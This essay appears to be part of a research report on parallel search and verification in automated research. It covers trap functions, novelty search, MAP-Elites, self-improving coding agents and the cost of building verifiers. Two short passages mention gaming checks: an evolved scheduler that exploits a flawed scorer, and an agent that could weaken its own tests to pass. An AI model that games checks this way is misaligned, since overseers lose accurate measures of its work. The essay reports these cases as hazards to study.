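Another 2026 experiment shows how much a more detailed score can reveal. A researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, asked 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment published in 2018 by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that experiment, two programs debate which digit a handwritten image shows, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six in total. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

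The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass/fail, so the ability seemed to appear all at once with GPT-5. GPT-4 got neither the judge nor the debate right. One of o1's three attempts contained a genuine version of the debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater help its opponent. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

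Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with 70% probability, it meets 9.8 on average but all 14 only 0.7% of the time. At 90%, it meets 12.6 on average and all 14 23% of the time. At 95%, it meets 13.3 on average and all 14 49% of the time. The average number of requirements met rises steadily, while the pass rate stays near zero and then climbs quickly.

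The researcher concludes that a task may look impossible to verify only because current attempts are too poor for any check to tell them apart. In 2023, even the list of 14 requirements would have done little to distinguish between bad attempts. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that finds no successes in a thousand attempts should examine how they failed before giving up or paying for a million more.

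This was one task with three attempts per model, and the researcher chose the requirements. The original experiment was public, so newer models may have seen more about it in training. The larger limitation for parallel search is that the researcher could list the requirements because somebody had already done the experiment. With an unsolved problem, the searcher has to guess which intermediate results count as progress, and rewarding the wrong ones can lead the search away from the solution.

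## Search when the score points the wrong way

In a *deceptive landscape*, following improvements in the score leads a search away from the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a person's fingers harder the more they pull. To get free, they have to push their fingers together first, which looks like a step backwards. When the signal is sparse, the searcher learns almost nothing from failures. In a deceptive landscape, failures do get different scores, but the better-scoring ones are the wrong ones to build on.

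### The four-bit trap

In 1987, David Goldberg, a pioneer of genetic algorithms, defined a problem as deceptive if small parts that look good on their own do not combine into the best solution. The standard examples are *trap functions*, which *A multiset model of multi-species evolution to solve big deceptive problems* (2015) credits to David Ackley.

*A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) uses a version in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones divided into blocks of equal length. A four-bit block scores 4 if it is all ones, and otherwise scores 3 minus its number of ones.

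| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Number of such blocks | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Steepest climbing starts from a random block, tries every one-bit change, makes the one that raises the score most, and repeats this until no change helps. From a block with three ones, the best change adds the fourth. From a block with one or two ones, every improvement removes a one, so the search ends at all zeros, where the score is 3 and no one-bit change raises it. Five of the 16 possible blocks have at least three ones, so steepest climbing succeeds with probability 5/16.

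Comparing averages doesn't help either. Blocks that start with a 0 score 1.5 on average, and blocks that start with a 1 score 1.125. Any two or three bits also score higher on average as zeros than as ones. Ones score higher only when all four bits are set together.

In a longer string, the blocks' scores add up, and the searcher has to get every block right.

| Blocks | Bits | Chance that one climb succeeds |
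|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 in 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 in 336 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 in 113,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 in 13 billion |
| 40 | 160 | 1 in 160 billion billion |

Restarting from new random strings works well for five blocks. With twenty blocks, each climb takes about 2,100 checks, and a success takes about 26 trillion checks on average. A thousand machines that each make a million checks a second would need about seven hours for twenty blocks and about 42 million years for forty.

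These checks are exact and use almost no resources, and the restarts divide perfectly among any number of machines, but a thousand times as many machines can handle only about six more blocks in the same time. Reliable, low-resource checks are therefore not enough for massively parallel search if the searchers all follow a misleading score and share no information.

A better search method makes far more difference. A climber stuck at all zeros in some blocks can escape only by changing all the bits of a block at once, as *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) points out for a similar trap. There are 1,581,580 sets of four bits among the 80. A searcher could try flipping each set separately, and the score would rise only for the blocks stuck at zero. Flipping all of those blocks would then solve the problem. This takes 1.6 million checks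 instead of 26 trillion, and all of them can run at the same time.

A searcher who knew which bits belonged together could try all 16 settings of each block in only 320 checks. Some algorithms try to learn the grouping from the candidates that score well. *iBOA* (2008) tests one of these on trap problems without giving the algorithm the grouping.

Wider steps become impractical when the blocks are larger. If the same 80 bits formed eight blocks of ten, there would be 1.6 trillion possible sets of ten bits to flip. If they formed a single block, the problem would be like finding a needle in a haystack, as *Revisiting Evolutionary Algorithms with On-the-Fly Population Size Adjustment* notes.

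Researchers designed traps to defeat hill climbing, so traps are weak evidence of how common deception is in practice. According to Lehman and Stanley, some specialists think the field has overemphasised deception, while Darrell Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, an algorithm called novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones rather than for making progress towards the goal. They first described it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008).

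The designer first chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour, such as by the place where a robot ends up. The algorithm keeps a population of current candidates and an archive of past ones that were unusually novel when they appeared. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in both groups:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours' behaviours. If k is 2 and a robot stops 1 metre and 3 metres from the two nearest earlier stopping points, its novelty is 2. One that stops 20 and 30 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 25, even if it went the wrong way. The most novel candidates produce the next ones through small random changes, and any candidate above a set threshold enters the archive. The algorithm also checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but uses the answer only to decide when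 to stop.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. A small neural network steered each robot. One version of the search rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, another for stopping somewhere new, and a third picked parents at random. They ran each version 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
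|---|---|---|
| Stopping somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Stopping close to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random parents) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third as many as the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than random selection. About one in 13 runs that rewarded closeness succeeded there, so repeated runs could still have found a solution. But counting failed runs, they used more than three million evaluations per success, over 70 times as many as novelty search, which used about 42,000.

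Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. The robot walked significantly further with controllers from novelty search than with those from a search that rewarded distance. Early in the search, a robot that throws itself forward gets a good distance score, but falling as far as possible probably doesn't lead to walking.

### The argument against ambitious objectives

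*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps a search reach it. A robot one step from the exit of a maze can get there by reducing its distance to the exit, but at the start of a long route the same measurement may be useless or misleading. The necessary intermediate steps, or *stepping stones*, often don't resemble the final result.

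Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* applies this to human invention. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll, but nobody in the early twentieth century was working towards it. A musician at that time who judged every song by its resemblance to rock and roll would have had little guidance.

Their best-known experimental evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred computer-generated pictures. A visitor picked the most appealing pictures from a small set, and the program produced variations on them. Visitors could also breed from pictures others had published. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, without meaning to make a car. Brian Woolley and Stanley later chose finished Picbreeder pictures as targets and had a program breed towards them, scoring each picture by its resemblance to the target. The program often failed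 to recreate the targets.

Picbreeder supports the claim that a score based on resemblance to the final result can mislead, but it is weaker evidence for giving up objectives. The visitors found many interesting pictures without trying to reach any particular one, so their success doesn't show how to reach a specific target, such as a car. They also judged every picture by eye, and their taste may have been a much more informative score than resemblance to a target. The historical examples have a similar weakness because they start from inventions that succeeded and leave out the aimless work that led nowhere.

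The argument therefore applies best to a laboratory that would accept any of many discoveries. A laboratory that needs a particular result still has to find it among all the novel ones.

### MAP-Elites, islands and POET

A searcher can keep unusual candidates without ignoring quality. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates into a grid by features the designer chooses, such as a robot's height and weight. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far. As *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* explains, the algorithm picks parents uniformly from all occupied cells. A new candidate has to beat only the occupant of its own cell, so a poor but unusual one can survive.

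In a trap with a single block of 20 bits, all ones scores 20 and any other string scores 19 minus its number of ones. Steepest climbing from a random start succeeds about once in 50,000 climbs. MAP-Elites does better if its grid has one cell for each possible number of ones and the search starts from all zeros, changing one random bit at a time. A string with nine ones scores worse than one with eight, but the search keeps both because they are in different cells. It gradually fills the grid and reaches all ones after about 1,100 checks on average, compared with about 524,000 for checking strings in random order without repeats.

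The search succeeds here mainly because the cells sort strings by their number of ones, which gives the searcher a valuable hint that the score does not contain. If the cells sorted strings by their first four bits instead, each cell would keep the string with the most zeros in its other 16 places, and the search would get stuck.

Another method divides the population into *islands* that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. This keeps a single high scorer from quickly taking over the whole population and lets different islands find different useful parts. In the trap with 20 four-bit blocks, a climber solves about six blocks on average. With 20 independent climbers, there is a 99% chance that every block is solved by at least one of them, but only about a one in 600 million chance that any one climber solves all 20.

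Combining those blocks would solve the problem, as pooling partial solutions did in Houghton's simulation. But the exchange has to keep each block whole, and the searcher may not know where the blocks begin and end. If the islands exchange candidates too often, they also become alike and lose the advantage of searching separately.

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, changes the problems along with the solutions. It creates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, trains a walker on each, and makes new courses by altering old ones. It also regularly tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker with one that does better. A skill learned on one course can thus help a walker learn another. POET's walkers mastered some courses that walkers trained on those courses alone failed to master.

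Current systems based on language models use some of these methods. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve among those that use MAP-Elites and cites another that uses islands.

### What counts as new

Novelty search can fail when there are too many ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, a robot could always stop somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, while rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. On another task, with a much larger range of possible solutions than the early mazes, selecting for novelty alone worked no better than selecting for performance.

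Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much the description of behaviour affects the search. In one experiment, each candidate placed four points on a 100-by-100 grid, and only the first point had to reach the far corner. When the description included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations, because a candidate could be novel by moving an irrelevant point. With three points in the description, 21 runs failed. With only the relevant point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average.

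Kistemaker and Whiteson then halved the number of distinct behaviours in two different ways. When they treated mirror-image positions with equal prospects of reaching the corner as the same, the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. When they merged positions with very different prospects, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. A good description therefore groups candidates whose descendants are likely to do equally well, but it is hard to know in advance which candidates those are. They conclude that finding such a description may be as difficult as solving the original problem.

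Describing a robot's behavior in more detail does not always hurt novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times along its route instead of once at the end, giving 400 numbers per robot, novelty search did about as well on the hard maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson think the extra numbers added little because a robot's earlier positions largely predicted its final one. On the medium maze, where earlier positions were less predictive, the final position alone worked better than eight positions along the route. But on a star-shaped maze the eight positions worked better, and Kistemaker and Whiteson could only suggest possible reasons.

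Describing behavior in too little detail can also hide the intermediate steps to a solution. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. A robot in a dead end and one on the right route can be equally far from the goal, so their descriptions could be identical.

Researchers have also reached different conclusions on the same benchmark. In the Santa Fe Trail, a program guides an artificial ant along a broken trail of food. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that Lehman and Stanley found novelty search more consistent on this task than search guided by the usual score. *Novelty-based Fitness* compared three ways of rewarding novelty with counting the food eaten, and the count gave better results overall. One compromise is to reward novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum standard of performance,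 which rules out much pointless variety.

Novelty search doesn't reduce the computing each check takes, either. The searcher still has to run each robot to see where it stops, which takes as much computing as measuring its distance from the goal. Comparing it with the archive adds a little more work, although Lehman and Stanley found that an archive of only 250 past behaviours was enough for the hard maze. Novelty search took about 35,000 evaluations per successful run on that maze, which is easy with a simulated robot but impossible for a laboratory that needs a large training run for each evaluation.

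### An archive of coding agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an archive to improve AI agents that write software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding problems.

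The search starts with one simple agent, built around a language model that stays the same throughout. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from the archive. It favors agents with higher scores and those with fewer offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked. The chosen agent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

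Every new agent first gets 10 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents that can still edit code get another 50, and only the strongest go on to 140 more. Testing in stages reduces the number of checks, but a run of 80 iterations on that benchmark still took about two weeks.

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared, as expected from the winner's curse. Much of the improvement was still real, because the agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development.

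A version without the archive, which always modified its most recent working agent, did worse on both benchmarks because one bad change made every later improvement harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

This is good evidence that keeping old versions helps, but weaker evidence that the search had to cross a valley, a stretch of lower scores between two good solutions. The version without an archive had to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. A fairer comparison would have been with a version that always built on the best agent so far. The two dips may also have been partly noise, because an agent that solves 40% of tasks has a random error of about 6 percentage points on a 60-task test.

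A 2026 successor also lets agents rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on tasks such as reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and report little or no progress when they removed the archive-based exploration. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how parents are chosen, using a measure based on an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This addresses the difficulty that Kistemaker and Whiteson identified, since an agent's own score may poorly predict what its descendants can achieve, but it requires creating and testing some descendants first.

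### Can language models cross the valley?

Random mutation can cross a valley only through small steps that lower the score or through one lucky jump. A language model may be able to propose the right jump directly. Suppose a climber has solved every block of the 80-bit trap except one. A random mutation that flips each bit with probability 1/80 will flip exactly the four remaining bits about once in 107 million attempts. A model that had read about such traps and recognised this one might suggest the right change on its first try.

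In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman and others proposed using language models as what *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls "intelligent mutation operators". *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) similarly argues that a model's changes are learned proposals, unlike the blind changes of a classical genetic algorithm.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports an encouraging result in protein design. It compared several language models with a standard genetic algorithm on a simulated problem in which the effect of one mutation depends strongly on others. The models' best sequences scored 59.5% to 103.8% higher than the algorithm's. But the algorithm's mutations changed only one position at a time, which is a serious handicap on a problem like this. Changing several positions at once might have closed part of the gap. The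 final scores also don't show whether the models jumped across low-scoring valleys or found a route around them.

A larger study, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that successful models mostly search close to solutions that already work. It had 15 models improve solutions to eight problems, including planning short routes between cities and writing rules for packing bins. Each model made 300 proposals per run. The best predictor of the final result was how often a model improved on the best solution so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as how well the model solved the problem without a search. The novelty of a model's proposals predicted almost nothing, and it helped only when the search stayed concentrated around good solutions.

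Steady refinement works very well on ordinary problems but fails on traps. The study does not show whether research problems are ordinary or traps, and its design made it hard to reach better solutions gradually by way of lower-scoring ones. The search drew parents from the top fifth of the population and discarded the lowest scorers once the population was full, so a promising solution with a poor score would seldom have had descendants. Most of the models also dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at jumping directly to distant solutions.

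Language models may also have blind spots that random mutation lacks. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a model asked to alter a program repeatedly will drift towards forms that were common in its training data. This would help when the solution resembles familiar code, but it could keep the search from reaching an unfamiliar solution, however many copies of the model take part. An archive cannot correct this by itself, because it can preserve only stepping stones that have already been proposed.

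## Why some searches need rounds and cannot be run all at once

Hill climbing, archives and islands all build new candidates from the results of old ones, so the searcher has to wait for those results. Such a search runs in *rounds*. In each round, the searcher proposes a batch of candidates, checks them all at the same time, and uses the results to choose the next batch. The elapsed time is

T = R × (G + D),

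where R is the number of rounds, G is the time it takes to generate a batch, and D is the delay before the results arrive. Extra workers who propose candidates leave D unchanged, so they shorten the search only if they reduce R. The formula also assumes enough machines to check a whole batch at once. If the batch is three times too large for the machines, each round includes three delays.

### A lock that reports progress

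Suppose a lock has a ten-digit code and shows, after each guess, how many leading digits are right. With ten guesses per round, the searcher tries every value of the first digit at once, then every value of the second, and so on, and opens the lock in at most ten rounds. With 100 guesses per round, the searcher can try every combination of the next two digits and needs five rounds, and with 10,000 guesses per round, the searcher needs three.

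The table gives the most rounds the searcher could need, and compares this lock with a silent one that only opens or stays shut.

| Guesses per round | Digits found per round | Rounds | Total guesses | Rounds for the silent lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 | 91 | 91 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 500 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 3,010 | 10 million |
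| 10,000 | 4 | 3 | 20,100 | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10 | 1 | 10 billion | 1 |

Going from one guess per round to ten makes the search about nine times faster. After that, each tenfold increase in guesses lets a round find only one more digit, so going from ten guesses to 10,000 makes the search 3.3 times faster.

Opening the silent lock is a needle-in-a-haystack search, so the work divides perfectly among workers. But it can take ten billion guesses, while the reporting lock takes at most 91 if the searcher makes one guess at a time.

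### A slow check costs money and time

Suppose each guess at the reporting lock costs $10 and the report takes a day. With ten guesses per round, opening the lock takes ten days and costs at most $1,000. With 10,000 per round, it takes three days and costs $201,000. If the report took 2.4 hours instead, ten guesses per round would open the lock in one day for the same $1,000, so making the check ten times faster shortens this search more than making a thousand times as many guesses per round.

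Slow checks also tend to cost more, because renting chips for a ten-day training run costs ten times as much as renting the same chips for a one-day run. A slow check therefore lengthens every round and, because of its cost, limits how many candidates each round can test.

Faster thinking shortens the planning in each round but not the check. If a researcher needs eight hours to plan each round and the check takes one, ten rounds take 90 hours, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster finishes in about 11. If planning takes one hour and the check takes eight, ten rounds also take 90 hours, but the faster thinker still needs about 80.

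AI agents that train models are already close to the second case. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents looked for better ways to train a language model after its initial training. The agents spent 3.6% of their time reading results, analysing them and deciding what to do, and most of the rest waiting for jobs. Instant reasoning would therefore have saved less than 4% of their time. Thinking twice as long about each experiment would have added less than 4%, which would have been worthwhile if it removed even one round in twenty.

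When checks take different lengths of time, a searcher who runs them in batches has to wait for the slowest check in each batch. If check times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the slowest of eight takes 2.7 hours on average. Hambardzumyan and colleagues avoid this wait by giving each worker a new candidate as soon as it finishes the last one. Eight GPUs (the chips that train models) then run about eight times as many experiments as one. However, the searcher has to propose each new candidate without the results of the seven experiments still running, so progress may not increase eightfold.

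### How many offspring per generation are worth having

Theorists have studied this trade-off in evolutionary algorithms. A simple one keeps the best n-bit string found so far. In each generation, it makes λ copies of the string, flips each bit of each copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the string with the best copy if that copy is at least as good. Each generation is one round of λ checks.

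Jansen, De Jong and Wegener (2005), in *On the choice of the offspring population size in evolutionary algorithms*, analysed how large λ can be before extra copies are partly wasted. When the score counts all the correct bits, the number of generations falls in proportion to λ only up to about ln n × ln ln n / ln ln ln n, ignoring constant factors. That is about 20 for a thousand bits and 38 for a million, so a problem a thousand times larger can use only about twice as many workers. When the score counts only the correct bits before the first mistake, as the lock does, the limit is much higher, about n.

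The limits differ because the chance that a single candidate improves on the current best differs between the problems. Early in the bit-counting problem, many copies are improvements, so making one or two per round is nearly as good as making a hundred. On the lock-like problem, only about one copy in n flips the bit that matters, so a searcher needs roughly n copies to expect an improvement in every round.

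Suppose a search needs 50 improvements, each building on the last, and each candidate has a 1% chance of being the next one. One worker checking one candidate per round needs 5,000 rounds on average. Ten workers need 523, a hundred need 79, and a thousand need 50, which is the minimum for any number of workers. The useful number of workers is therefore around 1/p, where p is the chance that a candidate is an improvement. In Karpathy's test, 20 of 700 experiments were improvements, which would put the useful number at about 35. But some of those improvements probably didn't depend on one another, so a larger team could have found several in the same round and combined them.

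A broader result covers every problem with a single best solution. Golnaz Badkobeh, Per Kristian Lehre and Dirk Sudholt proved in 2014 that a search with λ checks per round needs at least on the order of λn/ln λ + n ln n checks in total, as Doerr reports. Dividing by λ gives a minimum on the order of n/ln λ rounds. Halving that minimum requires squaring λ, for example from a thousand checks per round to a million. *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* extends the bound to problems with very many acceptable solutions and to the time needed to get close to one.

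### What a proposer that reasons can change

These theorems apply to a searcher that makes each candidate by randomly altering one earlier candidate, without combining several. It treats all bit positions alike, treats 0 and 1 alike, and uses no information about the problem except the candidates' scores. None of these assumptions holds for a human researcher or a language model.

A searcher who reasons from the scores can need far fewer rounds than one limited to random alterations. Suppose the target is a string of 1,000 bits and the score counts the correct ones. The searcher who reasons can check one string and all 1,000 of its one-bit changes in the first round, work out the whole target from the scores, and submit it in the second. With the same number of checks per round, random alterations take about n/ln λ rounds, where n is the number of bits and λ is the number of checks per round.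 This comes to about 145 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

Reasoning helps less with the lock, because no guess reveals anything about the fifth digit until the first four are right. If the searcher has no idea what the digits are, the table above still applies. But if the searcher can narrow each digit down to two possibilities, perhaps by knowing the owner's habits, ten guesses per round are enough to try every combination of the next three digits, and the lock opens in four rounds. With 100 guesses per round it opens in two, and with 1,024 it opens in one. Better guesses therefore make large batches more useful and also reduce the number of checks needed.

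SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, reported a similar change after giving an AI agent 16 GPUs for the training experiments in Karpathy's setup. An agent with one GPU tries one change at a time and keeps what works, but this agent ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments that varied several settings together, which can reveal pairs of changes that help only in combination. It also tested six model widths in one round, saw the trend, and picked the best.

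SkyPilot reports that the agent reached the same best result nine times faster than a sequential search, while running about nine times as many experiments per hour. That would mean the parallel search wasted almost no experiments. But Claw Times describes the sequential search as simulated, and if the simulation just replayed the same experiments more slowly, the ninefold speed-up would follow from the slower rate alone.

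### Serial and parallel runs compared

A fair test of how much rounds matter would give a serial search and a parallel one the same number of experiments. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering problems such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it, reports that a wider search is more varied and easier to run in parallel. It also reports that, with a fixed budget, a long chain of candidates that build on earlier results remains crucial for improvements that are hard to achieve.

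In the benchmark's searches, the chance of an improvement at step t fell roughly as 1/t, and the size of the kth improvement fell roughly as 1/k. These trends allow a rough estimate of what a search would lose by dividing 256 evaluations among 16 independent chains of 16 steps. If the trends held exactly, a single chain of 256 steps would make about six improvements, and a chain of 16 steps would make between three and four. Because later improvements are smaller, the short chain would get nearly 80% of the long chain's total gain, and picking the best of the 16 short chains would recover part of the rest. This estimate comes from average trends, so a direct test could give a different answer.

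A search with no feedback soon stalls. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services, with 64 proposals per run. When the model wrote every program from the same prompt, the best score barely improved after the first few programs. When it wrote 16 and then revised the better ones in 12 rounds of four, the score kept improving. Together with the pattern in *Frontier-Eng*, this suggests that the first dozen or so rounds help much more than the next hundred, though the two studies used different tasks and methods.

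Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found no single best way to divide a fixed budget of proposals between more runs and longer runs. They ran three evolutionary search methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 proposals each, and used the logs to calculate how well other divisions of the same budget would have done. On a task about scheduling work for language models, with about 800 proposals, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 and another with 36 runs of 22. This difference means little, because going from one full run to forty improved both methods' scores by less than 0.1%. On a task about planning data transfers, where more runs helped more, all three methods still did best with only 5 to 7 runs, each making 114 to 162 proposals in sequence.

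Parallel runs also exposed a flaw in one of the checks. In two of the 40 runs of one method, a scheduling program scored more than four times the previous best by scheduling one transaction and ignoring the other 99. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, and the chance that at least one of 40 runs finds it is 87%.

Other comparisons mostly measure time instead of progress per experiment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents tested ideas on real robots and copied successful methods from one another. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method, but each extra pair also ran extra experiments. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a team of agents with other systems on biomedical tasks, using equal compute for experiments. But the team had only one GPU per task, so the experiments that needed it ran one after another.

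*AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising several agents that were trying to speed up GPU programs. Agents that shared findings and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that shared findings but had no specialised roles. The 33.9% reduction is larger than any measured against independent agents, so sharing without roles must have done worse than independent work in at least one case. Zhou and colleagues warn that broad sharing can make agents explore the same ideas, as happens with islands that exchange candidates too often.

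Agents may also manage parallel work badly. In one *ResearchGym* (2026) trial, an agent started three training runs at once, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Agents allowed to run jobs in parallel got worse results than those that ran them in sequence. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that eight leading models, working without help, spent only 52% of their GPU time on work the answer needed. One agent kept its GPUs busy 93% of the time and still took 19 hours to reach the right answer. These failures come from poor planning, so better models may avoid them.

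None of this gives a reliable estimate for AI research. The equal-budget comparisons used engineering and programming tasks with automatic scores, and the tests on AI research either varied the number of experiments or ran them in sequence. A full comparison is hardly possible for the slowest checks, because a single chain of 256 week-long training runs would take almost five years.

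## Turning an expensive check into a cheap one

If a check is too slow or too expensive, a laboratory can try to build a better verifier before it starts searching. As Wei points out, preparing an answer key or test cases makes later checks quick, though this sometimes helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous players settles most answers, but somebody still has to look up an obscure name.

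Searchers can partly choose how much work each check takes, and a large search gives them a reason to reduce it. This is the main reply to the claim that checks requiring a lot of work limit parallel search.

### When a verifier pays for itself

Suppose a human review costs $100 per candidate, while a test suite costs $50,000 to write and $1 to run on each candidate. With N candidates, the suite is cheaper if 50,000 + N is less than 100N, which first happens at 506 candidates. In general, a verifier pays for itself once N exceeds F/(h − c), where F is the cost of building it, and h and c are the costs per candidate of the old and new checks.

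| Candidates | Human review | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $50,100 |
| 506 | $50,600 | $50,506 |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | $1.05 million |

A laboratory with 100 candidates should review them by hand, while one with a million would save almost $99 million by writing the suite. So checks in a field may be expensive today only because nobody has had enough candidates to make a better verifier worth building. AI researchers could change this by producing more candidates and by writing the suite themselves. If they cut the suite's cost to $5,000, it would pay for itself after 51 candidates.

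The suite also saves time. Ten reviewers who each check 20 candidates a day need 50 working days to check 10,000, while a suite might take a month to write and an hour to run.

The comparison assumes that the suite is as accurate as a reviewer. If it isn't, a person can review the candidates that pass. When 1% pass, this adds an average of $1 per candidate and raises the break-even point only from 506 to 511. The saving disappears if the suite passes most wrong candidates or rejects nearly all the correct ones.

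### Test suites

To build a test suite, someone lists inputs and works out the right result for each. Running the suite then shows which tests a program passes. A program can pass them all and still have faults that appear only on other inputs, and these false passes limit what a larger search can achieve.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) grades verifiers for programming problems by the share of wrong programs they reject. Its artificial verifiers reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of them. If 10% of programs are correct and all of those pass, only 31% of the programs that the 75% verifier accepts are correct. A verifier that rejected 99% of wrong programs would raise this to 92%. The strongest verifier in the experiment combines the public and private tests for each problem. Those tests also define which programs count as correct, so the experiment can't detect errors in them.

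Automatic checks can also be too strict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that checkers based on fixed rules can reject equivalent answers. For example, a checker may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2.

The searching agent can write the tests itself. Cunningham recommends asking a model for an answer together with a way of verifying it, as programmers already do when they ask for a program and a set of tests. Producing tests this way takes very little effort, but the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and its tests. An agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write a calendar that includes 29 February 2100, along with a test that expects that date. The test will accept this calendar and reject a correct one. Running a thousand copies of the agent probably won't help, because most of them will make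 the same mistake.

A person who reads the tests before the search begins can catch such a mistake for every candidate at once, so if human attention is scarce, reviewing the tests is usually a better use of it than reviewing programs. The agent must also not be able to edit the tests during the search, because it could then pass by weakening them.

### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check a proof line by line in place of a referee. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and computer science. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts ran to 249 pages and that all ten had Lean proofs with no step left unproven. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from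 recent papers without citing them properly. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

Two months later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

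Checking did not keep up, and only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

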